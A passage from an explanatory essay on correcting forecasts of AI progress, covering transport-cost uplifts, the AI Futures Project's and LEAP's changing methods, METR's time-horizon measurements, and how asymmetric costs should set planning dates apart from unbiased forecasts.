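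These figures suggest that budgets became more realistic, not that projects became cheaper, since Park's budgets include the uplifts. The improvement was probably smaller than the fall from 38% to 5% implies, because the two studies measured different things. Mott MacDonald's review covered many kinds of project, not just transport. Park left out cancelled projects and counted only cost increases after the designs were complete, when estimates are usually better than at the outline stage. Separate research on British railways gives some support for an improvement. The government's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reports that once estimates included uplifts and contingencies, costs rose by only 7% on average.

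The uplifts corrected the average but left individual projects very hard to predict. Park's British projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. In *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020), which the consultancy Oxford Global Projects wrote for the Department for Transport using its own database, IT projects overran by 42% on average, but the median IT project finished on budget. Adding 42% to every IT budget would therefore make most of them too large. It would be more accurate to keep the median and allow for a substantial chance of a very large overrun, much as forecasters of MATH scores should have done before Minerva.

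Researchers call this general approach reference class forecasting because it compares a new project with similar past ones. In *Reference class forecasting* (2025), Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 papers on the method and found generally positive but mixed results. One researcher saw no clear reason for Iceland's road authority to adopt it, because the authority's forecasts were already good enough. For 57 dams financed by the World Bank, the method screened out some bad projects but also rejected some that would have been worthwhile.

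### What AI forecasters lack

British planners' main advantage over AI forecasters is a large number of similar, finished cases. Oxford Global Projects considers 20–30 similar past projects enough for useful estimates, and its database has 977 road projects. The early AI record contains perhaps two or three independent surprises. An AI forecaster can enlarge the sample by adding forecasts of chess, solar power or railways, but these are less similar and, as the energy record shows, may have the opposite bias.

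British planners also avoid correcting for the same risk twice. Oxford Global Projects removes any allowance for risk from the original estimates before measuring overruns, and the Treasury's planners add the uplift to an estimate that has no such allowance. Adjusting an AI panel's forecasts risks correcting twice, because panels usually publish only their final forecasts, which may already include a correction for past underestimation.

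The causes of the bias are also more stable in public projects than in AI forecasting. A planner who wants approval has the same reason to give a low estimate every year, and each project's new team starts out optimistic. Most AI forecasters gain nothing from underestimating progress and can change their assumptions once they see their errors. But planners can adapt too. Park notes a concern that they will become more optimistic if they know someone will adjust their estimates.

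In these fields, correcting forecasts in one direction worked when the cause of the errors lasted long after the errors were measured. British transport planners continued to have incentives to give low estimates, and forecasters continued to expect too little from solar power. For life expectancy, the correction would have worked for decades and then failed when the trend changed. For green hydrogen, a correction based on solar power's record would have been in the wrong direction. Knowing what caused past errors and whether that cause is still present is therefore more useful than knowing that the errors continued for a long time.

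## How have forecasting groups changed their methods?

No AI forecasting group has published a rule for how much to raise its forecasts, though HM Treasury publishes the percentages that British planners must add to their estimates. The groups have instead changed what they measure, how often they forecast and whom they ask. The AI Futures Project and a few individual forecasters say they made some of their changes because AI progress surprised them. The Forecasting Research Institute, METR and Metaculus also changed their methods after the forecasting misses of 2022, but mostly for other reasons.

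### Rescaling a scenario

When AI Futures Project graded AI 2027 in early 2026, it also explained how to turn the grade into a new forecast:

1. Write a detailed path for how the future will go, with dates.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly following the path and, if so, measure how fast they are moving along it.
4. Speed up or slow down the rest of the path to match.

Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario on 3 April 2025. On its central path, a superhuman coder, an AI that outperforms a company's best programmers, arrives 23 months later, in March 2027. At 75% of the predicted pace, the wait becomes:

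23 months / 0.75 = 30.7 months

That moves the superhuman coder's arrival to late October 2027, assuming progress continues at the same fraction of the predicted pace. About 16.4 months had passed by mid-August 2026, when the group used the 75% figure. Events had therefore covered 12.3 months of the scenario, leaving 10.7 months before the superhuman coder. The table shows how the date changes if the pace changes.

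| Pace after mid-August 2026 | Remaining wait | Superhuman coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 months | Late May 2028 |
| 75% | 14 months | Late October 2027 |
| 100% | 11 months | Early July 2027 |

The ratio could rise or fall. In its first grading, AI Futures Project calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's final year, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. It then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the period to mid-2028 through mid-2030. But in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's speed-up of research at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario, so by that measure alone the superhuman coder would already be due.

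This is the closest any of these groups has come to the Treasury's method. So far it has moved forecast dates later, and it had little influence on the group's own forecasts. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo used it to move his median date by only one month.

### Three ways to date one milestone

The AI Futures Project bases its main forecasts on a model that it has revised several times. The version in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027, largely because it projected that AI would speed up research less before that point. It used METR's time horizons to estimate how capable an AI would need to be to fully automate coding.

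In April 2026, the group changed the model's inputs because coding agents had improved faster than it expected. AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. For a horizon to grow from an hour and a half to most of a working year, it must double about ten times, which would take 55 months at the old rate and 40 at Kokotajlo's new one. The model's dates are earlier than this calculation implies because progress accelerates in the model.

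In August, the group added two more ways of estimating when an automated coder would arrive. It defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland and colleagues explain that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about how much the trend will steepen. These are objections to using time horizons as the measure, and the group does not present the change as a response to a missed forecast.

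One addition, which the group prefers, uses the coding speed-up, or how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. A speed-up of 1 means AI gives no help, so the simplest version of the method subtracts 1 and assumes the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo used a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The remainder must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the method forecasts an automated coder in May 2028.

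The result depends heavily on the current speed-up, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of about 4x in April, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, and starting from 1.2x would give May 2029. Staff probably overrate the help they get. METR thought its own figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in the study.

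The other addition uses the leading company's revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The model extends that relationship, and the forecasters guess what the company's revenue would be when it first built an automated coder. Revenue depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers, as well as on capability.

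All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. But the same person chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously chosen inputs that supported its existing views, although it tried not to look at the results first.

Each forecaster weights the three methods, runs the model with their own inputs and then adjusts the result by judgement.

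| August 2026 | Main adjustment to the model's result | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Slightly earlier and more confident | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | Less confident | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | Later, for unknown errors and possible shortages of data | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

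Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, but he lowered this to 60% because the model might have left something out. The three people's medians span more than two years even though they all use the same model, so anyone who wants to correct "the AI Futures Project's forecast" has to choose which median to use.

The group also decided in August to forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically possible. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, but some authors had assumed no such slowdown. This inconsistency makes the older forecasts harder to score. If AI arrived late because of regulation, it would be unclear whether a forecast from 2025 had been wrong.

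### When the model was surprised

The AI Futures Project planned to update its forecasts every quarter, and by November 2026 it had published three updates that year. The last was mainly a response to METR's estimate of the speed-up from AI at Anthropic. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model had given that result less than a 4% chance.

Lifland and colleagues responded by filtering their model's simulated futures, each of which rests on different assumptions. They kept only the futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. In those futures, the median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the speed-up to have been 1.2 in May, because in most of the futures that matched the November figure alone, the speed-up had grown faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7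 over those months.

Filtering has an advantage over a flat correction because it changes the assumptions that led to the miss, which also changes the forecast for every later date. But here it discards at least 96% of even the most aggressive forecaster's simulated futures and relies on the few that remain, which come from the edge of the model, where its assumptions are most extreme. If the model is wrong in a way that no choice of inputs can fix, filtering won't reveal the mistake. The group looked for the cause of the miss but reached no strong conclusion.

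It also compared the filtered model with several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These are a useful check because they don't depend on the whole model being right, although most still rely on evidence from Anthropic.

### From one tournament to a repeated panel

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT as a single tournament in 2022, and many of the tournament's questions will not have answers until 2030 or later. In June 2025, the institute began LEAP, a series of surveys planned to run for three years. LEAP's first report describes a panel of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

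Each survey wave has a theme, such as scientific discovery, robotics or security. Some questions had deadlines as early as the end of 2025, so the institute can check some of the panel's forecasts while the surveys are still running. It also plans to repeat many questions to see how the same panellists' views change. Panellists explain their answers, and they wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three waves. Explanations written before the result is known are much better evidence of why a forecast missed than those written afterwards.

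The institute justifies LEAP by saying that little work had systematically mapped what different kinds of experts expect from AI, and that policymakers need such forecasts. It doesn't present LEAP as a way to correct the XPT's underestimates, but it does intend to use the results to find out which people and groups are most accurate. That could eventually support giving some panellists more weight, which is a different remedy from raising everyone's forecasts.

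The institute has also tried asking forecasters in advance how they would react to new evidence. METR (2025) describes a pilot that the two organisations ran with eight people experienced in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The main question was about effective compute, a measure that combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. Participants gave the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, or three times as fast.

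| Median probability | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Without any condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The superforecasters would more than double their estimate after such a result, while the specialists would hardly change theirs. Neither group thought they would learn much if AI beat people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, since many participants already expected this by 2027.

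Eighteen people are too few to support strong conclusions about forecasters in general, but the method is promising. If AI manages the month-long projects and the superforecasters are still at 8%, it will be clear before 2029 that they updated less than they said they would. The superforecasters were selected in a more traditional way, through an American intelligence tournament or the platform Good Judgment Open, so their records are little evidence of how well they forecast AI.

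### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP's first wave described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), a critic objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, AI could complete about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and could plan and book a family's holiday as well as a good travel agent. Panellists had no option for little or no progress, which the critic thought would lead them to expect more progress than they otherwise would.

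One of the LEAP report's authors replied that panellists only had to choose the closest match, so anyone who expected less progress could choose "slow". Some panellists even thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The past year has made that scenario look less ambitious, at least in research. The scenario left genuine scientific breakthroughs almost entirely to human-run labs, but in 2026 AI solved major open problems in mathematics. To settle whether the wording influenced the answers, the institute would still have to ask the question in two ways and compare the results, as the critic pointed out.

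A second objection was that the institute had reported predicted shares of panellists as probabilities. It said the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance, but the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. An expert who was certain that 23% would choose rapid progress, 28% slow and 49% moderate would give the reported answers while thinking there was no chance that rapid progress would be the most popular choice.

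The institute accepted this point after another forum writer, titotal, also made it. By 2 December 2025 it had changed its report and public summary to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It did not change the answers, and the report's author largely defended the question's design. A reader who thought LEAP's forecasts were too low, and raised the 23% to 30% because panels have underestimated AI before, would have been adjusting a probability that the experts never gave.

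### Harder tests and AI forecasters

METR has repeatedly changed its measurements because AI models have kept becoming too capable for them. In January 2026, it expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). By February, the best models could do almost all of the larger set, according to METR (2026). The November version added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of the judgement tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their announcement that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

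METR made these changes to keep its tests useful, but revisions can also change the measured size of past forecasting errors. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. At the latest doubling rate, a 20% cut equals about five weeks of progress. A forecast based on the old figures but scored against the new ones would look slightly too optimistic because of the correction alone.

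Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether equal multiples of a time horizon represent equal progress. Fithian reanalyses 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and finds that tasks taking people 30 minutes are not much harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. A system's horizon can therefore rise from three minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of two to 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to the one METR assumes. Forecasters who extend the trend would do better to fit it to horizons longer than 30 minutes, because they may otherwise mistake easy gains below that length for rapid progress.

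Other groups have changed their methods less, or in ways that have little to do with AI's past progress. Epoch AI's combined index and its tests of trend lines give panels a baseline for their forecasts. AI Impacts has repeated many of its questions from 2016, which makes its surveys easy to compare but preserves problems such as the large effect of wording on answers.

Metaculus has added AI forecasters. It runs tournaments for bots that research a question and submit a probability, and compares the best bots with its top human forecasters. The humans did better in all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Metaculus extended the recent trend to estimate that a simple bot could overtake the top humans around June 2027. Bots may do little to correct underestimates of AI progress, because their built-in knowledge ends with their training data, and a bot that doesn't find the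 latest benchmark scores will start from outdated information.

Metaculus has also tested a correction based on past errors, using its bots' forecasts. It applied Platt scaling, the log-odds correction, and improved the bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. The gain is small but very unlikely to be chance. The correction makes probabilities more or less extreme on questions about every subject, so its success is not evidence that forecasters should predict faster AI progress. Metaculus could make this correction because the bots had answered many questions in a short time, which no panel on AI progress has done.

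### Have the changes made forecasts more accurate?

None of these groups has tested its old and new methods on the same AI questions. The best evidence is limited and comes from individuals who looked for the cause of their own errors.

Todd found two mistakes in his early forecasts for LEAP. He had often assumed that progress would fall halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster trend continued. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as similar to a rise from 10% to 12%, when it is closer to a rise from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, these three increases are 0.71, 0.20 and 0.81, so his correction is about right. In August 2025 he had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% by September.

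Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and his forecasts then became more accurate. His forecast of six hours for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 does look close. But LEAP asked for that forecast in spring 2026, about eight months before the deadline, while he made his FrontierMath forecast 16 months ahead. Forecasts over shorter periods are usually more accurate whatever method people use. Todd also thinks his median forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies' revenue may be too high.

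Redwood Research traced an error to one estimate of how much longer time horizons are on easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks. Revising that estimate raises forecasts for such tasks without raising other forecasts as much. The author separately raised the forecast for overall progress in 2026 because AI seemed to have become useful at a lower level of ability than expected.

In 2022, Steinhardt considered a general upward adjustment for past underestimates, but it hardly changed his forecast. Cotra raised her time-horizon forecast in January 2026, but Planned Obsolescence attributes the increase to signs that recent growth was faster than the long-run trend, so it was not a correction of that kind.

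The AI Futures Project's experience shows how hard it is to judge a forecasting method before the events it forecasts. In August 2026, Lifland was still glad that he had set a later date for a superhuman coder than the model behind AI 2027 did. If the group's November forecasts for 2027 are right, that adjustment made his forecast less accurate than the model's.

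## Should planning for early arrival change the forecast itself?

Some people want earlier forecasts for a reason unrelated to past errors. If advanced AI arrives before governments and companies have prepared, the harm could be far greater than the harm from preparing too soon. That is a good reason to prepare early, but it isn't evidence about when AI will arrive. Similarly, a traveller may leave for the airport an hour early because missing the flight would be worse than waiting an hour, even if they don't expect a traffic jam.

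### When one kind of error costs more

Granger (2001), in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, a reprint of a 1969 paper, argues that in economics and management an error in one direction often costs more than an equal error in the other. Economists call this asymmetric loss. Forecasters often treat the two errors as equally bad, but Granger suggests adding a constant to the forecast to move it away from the more expensive one.

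A constant adjustment is only a rough solution, because the best adjustment depends on how uncertain the forecast is. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997) work out the best adjustment in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*. If the forecast is bell-shaped and planning too late is four times as bad as planning too early by the same amount, it is 0.84 standard deviations. That means planning for arrival about 2.5 years before the median if the standard deviation is three years, and about five years before it if the standard deviation is six.

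Christoffersen and Diebold call the adjusted number the optimal forecast, even though it is deliberately biased. That name makes sense when a single user will act on the number. AI forecasts have many users, and the same error can have different consequences for different users, so it is clearer to leave the forecast unbiased and call the adjusted number a planning date.

### The planning-date rule

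Suppose a government is deciding when to have its AI safeguards ready. Each year they are ready before AI arrives costs one unit, for idle staff and equipment. Each year that AI is here without them does harm equal to four units. Let *p* be the chance that AI arrives before the planned date.

If the government postpones the date by a day, there is a chance *p* that it adds a day of late readiness, at the rate of four units a year. There is a chance 1 − *p* that it saves a day of early readiness, at the rate of one unit a year. Postponing is worthwhile while 4*p* is less than 1 − *p*, so the best date is where the two are equal:

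4*p* = 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = 1/5, or 20%

The government should be ready by the date with a 20% chance of earlier arrival. For other costs, the rule is:

*p* = cost of an early year / (cost of an early year + cost of a late year)

Christoffersen and Diebold derive the same formula and note that it doesn't require a bell-shaped forecast. The table applies it to an invented forecast made at the start of 2027, with a median wait of ten years and an 80% interval from mid-2030 to late 2054.

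| Cost of a late year, compared with an early one | Chance of earlier arrival | Planning date |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter as much | 80% | Mid-2046 |
| The same | 50% | Start of 2037 |
| Twice as much | 33% | Early 2034 |
| Four times as much | 20% | Early 2032 |
| Nine times as much | 10% | Mid-2030 |

The government in the example should be ready by early 2032, almost five years before the median. Its average cost would be 10.3 units, compared with 14.2 if it planned for the median. It can prepare this early while still believing that AI will probably arrive after 2032.

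The rule assumes that the harm grows steadily with each year of lateness. But a disaster soon after AI arrives might do the same harm however late the safeguards were. If that harm were as bad as being ready 50 years too early, the government should be ready once AI's chance of arriving reaches 2% a year, which in this forecast happens around mid-2028. People who share a forecast can therefore disagree by years about when to be ready.

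### Counting the same concern twice

Now suppose the forecaster worries that governments are complacent and shortens every waiting time by 30%. The published median moves from the start of 2037 to the start of 2034. The government doesn't know about this, applies the 20% rule to the published forecast, and plans for mid-2030. By the forecaster's real beliefs, the chance of AI arriving before then is only 10%, so the government is behaving as if a late year cost nine times as much as an early one. The forecaster and the government have each allowed for the same danger. (Correcting twice for past underestimates is a different mistake, because it counts the same evidence twice.)

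If the forecaster had shortened the waits because of evidence, such as a record of milestones arriving early, mid-2030 would be the right planning date.

The mistake raises this government's average cost by only 4%, because costs change slowly near the best date, whereas planning for the median would have raised it by 38%. But others use the forecast too. A hospital deciding when to stop training radiologists might lose four times as much by stopping a year too soon as by stopping a year too late. It should plan for the date by which arrival is 80% likely, which is mid-2046. If it used the altered forecast, it would stop almost six years sooner.

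Caution also compounds when several people each add some. In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser examined how American regulators estimated cancer risks from chemicals. At each step, the regulators tended to choose the assumption that gave the higher risk. If an estimate multiplies five independent factors and each is double its expected value, the result is 32 times its expected value. For one dry-cleaning chemical, analysts who considered two values for each of three factors got estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000.

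Nichols and Zeckhauser thought the uneven caution did more damage than the high estimates. Regulators exaggerated some risks much more than others, so they could not use the estimates to decide which risks to tackle first, and the public might have ended up less safe. The same could happen if AI forecasters moved their dates earlier out of caution and pandemic forecasters made no similar adjustment. A government dividing money between the two dangers would spend too much on AI.

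### Planning for a range of dates

A single planning date can't cover every kind of preparation, because some projects take months and others take decades. In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord (2026), a researcher at Oxford University, argues for planning across the whole range of possible arrival dates. He forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He thinks everyone's forecast should be roughly this broad, because well-informed experts disagree and none of them has good reason to assume the others are wrong.

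Even forecasters known for early dates give wide ranges. When Ord wrote in March 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for AI matching top human experts ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's forecast implied a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next one and 37% later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have had about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

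Ord compares this to a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan now, and it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, which will take years. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of an interview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2026), adds that individuals can specialise rather than prepare for every date, as long as somebody is working on each plausible period.

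Slow projects lose less of their value than people tend to assume. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. If a project is worthless once AI arrives, and *p* is the chance that AI arrives before the project has an effect, the project needs to be worth 1/(1 − *p*) times as much as a quick alternative to match it. That is 1.25 times at 20%, twice at 50% and ten times at 90%. Ord thinks that founding a research field or building an institution can sometimes be worth even ten times as much. His rough guess is that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time.

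An unfinished project may also keep some value after AI arrives. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that AI systems could continue incomplete theoretical work on AI safety, and would need people's partial results as a starting point. One reader accepted this in a reply but guessed that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful, because the same hours could go into making existing systems safer.

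The best argument for concentrating on early arrival is that the same work may do more good if AI comes soon, because fewer people will have worked on making it safe. Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance, and a year's work would do three times as much good in that case as it would otherwise. Early arrival then accounts for 43% of the work's expected benefit, since 0.2 × 3 is 0.6 and 0.8 × 1 is 0.8. This justifies giving early arrival much more attention than its probability alone suggests, but it doesn't change the 20% forecast.

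Early scenarios don't always offer more leverage, though. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It estimates that, if people keep control of AI, the future would be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a very early transition is more likely to concentrate power in a few hands. Reducing the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

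According to Forethought, experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately might manage that. Funders probably couldn't, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in so little time. People working on problems other than AI takeover may have the most leverage if AI takes more than ten years. Forethought calls its note rough, and the percentages rest on guesses about politics at least as uncertain as the timelines. Still, the note gives people with the same forecast a good reason to plan for different dates.

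Another argument for starting with urgent work is that people can turn to slower projects later if AI hasn't arrived. This works for projects that can wait, but a ten-year effort to build a research community or prepare a treaty won't finish until 2042 if it starts in 2032, however much money it gets. Forethought agrees that putting off some of this work has drawbacks.

### Moving public forecasts to prompt action

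A forecaster might accept all this in private and still want to publish an earlier date, because ministers who hear "2037" may do nothing until 2035 but may prepare at about the right time if they hear "2032". Ord thinks governments give far too little attention to the chance that AI will arrive soon, so the worry about complacency is reasonable.

But forecasters can't choose who reads their work, and a forecast exaggerated for ministers would also reach people who already work on AI safety. Ord suspects that many of them put too much weight on early arrival, so the exaggeration would make their plans worse while it improved the government's.

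It would also be badly calibrated. If the forecaster in the example shortened the waits for many independent milestones by 30%, only about a third of the milestones would arrive by their published median dates, rather than half. Readers who noticed would add years back, and they might do the same to forecasters who had reported their real beliefs.

Exaggeration would also make past forecasts much less useful for detecting bias. Suppose a panel expects a milestone in 2037, publishes 2034 out of caution, and the milestone arrives in 2034. The published forecast looks perfect even though the panel underpredicted progress by three years, so nobody could use that result to correct the panel's next forecast.

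Although the *AI 2027* scenario was not a firm prediction, Ord expects some people to dismiss its authors, and perhaps everyone with similar concerns, if 2027 passes without dramatic change. Readers would have much better grounds for distrust if the authors had deliberately moved their probabilities.

### Publishing forecasts and planning advice separately

British officials have long published planning figures that they don't expect to come true, with mixed results. In July 2009 England's Chief Medical Officer, Liam Donaldson, gave 65,000 deaths as a "reasonable worst case" for swine flu. He warned that this was not a prediction and that he could not estimate the likely number (Laurance 2009, *NHS prepares for 65,000 deaths from swine flu*). The pandemic killed 460 people in the UK. A committee of MPs later found that the figure had been useful to the health service but had led to sensationalised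 reporting (PharmaTimes, *Swine flu*). Calling a number a planning figure probably won't stop readers from mistaking it for a forecast if they have no likely outcome to compare it with.

Different planners can also need different numbers. A flu planning document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) sets a worst case of about 750,000 deaths for national planning, though it describes that outcome as unlikely. For local planning, it recommends preparing for up to 300,000 additional deaths nationwide over 15 weeks, or about 3,000 in an area with 700,000 people.

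AI forecasters could first publish probabilities that don't take into account the consequences of being wrong. In the invented example, they would give a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2030, 20% by early 2032, 50% by the start of 2037 and 80% by mid-2046, and state whether these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. *Evaluating density forecasts* (Diebold, Gunther and Tay, 1997) offers ways to test such a distribution whatever consequences errors have for its users, so the forecasters don't have to guess those consequences.

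The planning advice could then go in a separate document, preferably written by different people. One recommendation might be that agencies be ready by early 2032 if being ready a year late is four times as bad for them as being ready a year early. Nichols and Zeckhauser favour the same division between estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it. This division makes it harder for politicians to alter estimates to suit their policies, and it stops scientists from making policy choices unnoticed.

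Only the probabilities should go into the forecasters' record. If the forecast is right, AI will arrive after the 20% planning date four times out of five, so scoring that date as a prediction would usually make the planners look as if they had expected AI too soon. Keeping the forecast and the plan in separate documents also shows why a planning date has changed. If safeguards became cheaper, so that each year of being late cost nine times as much as each year of being early, the date would move from early 2032 to mid-2030 without any news about AI. If a new model made early arrival more likely, the forecasters would change the probabilities, and the planners would apply the same rule to the new probabilities.
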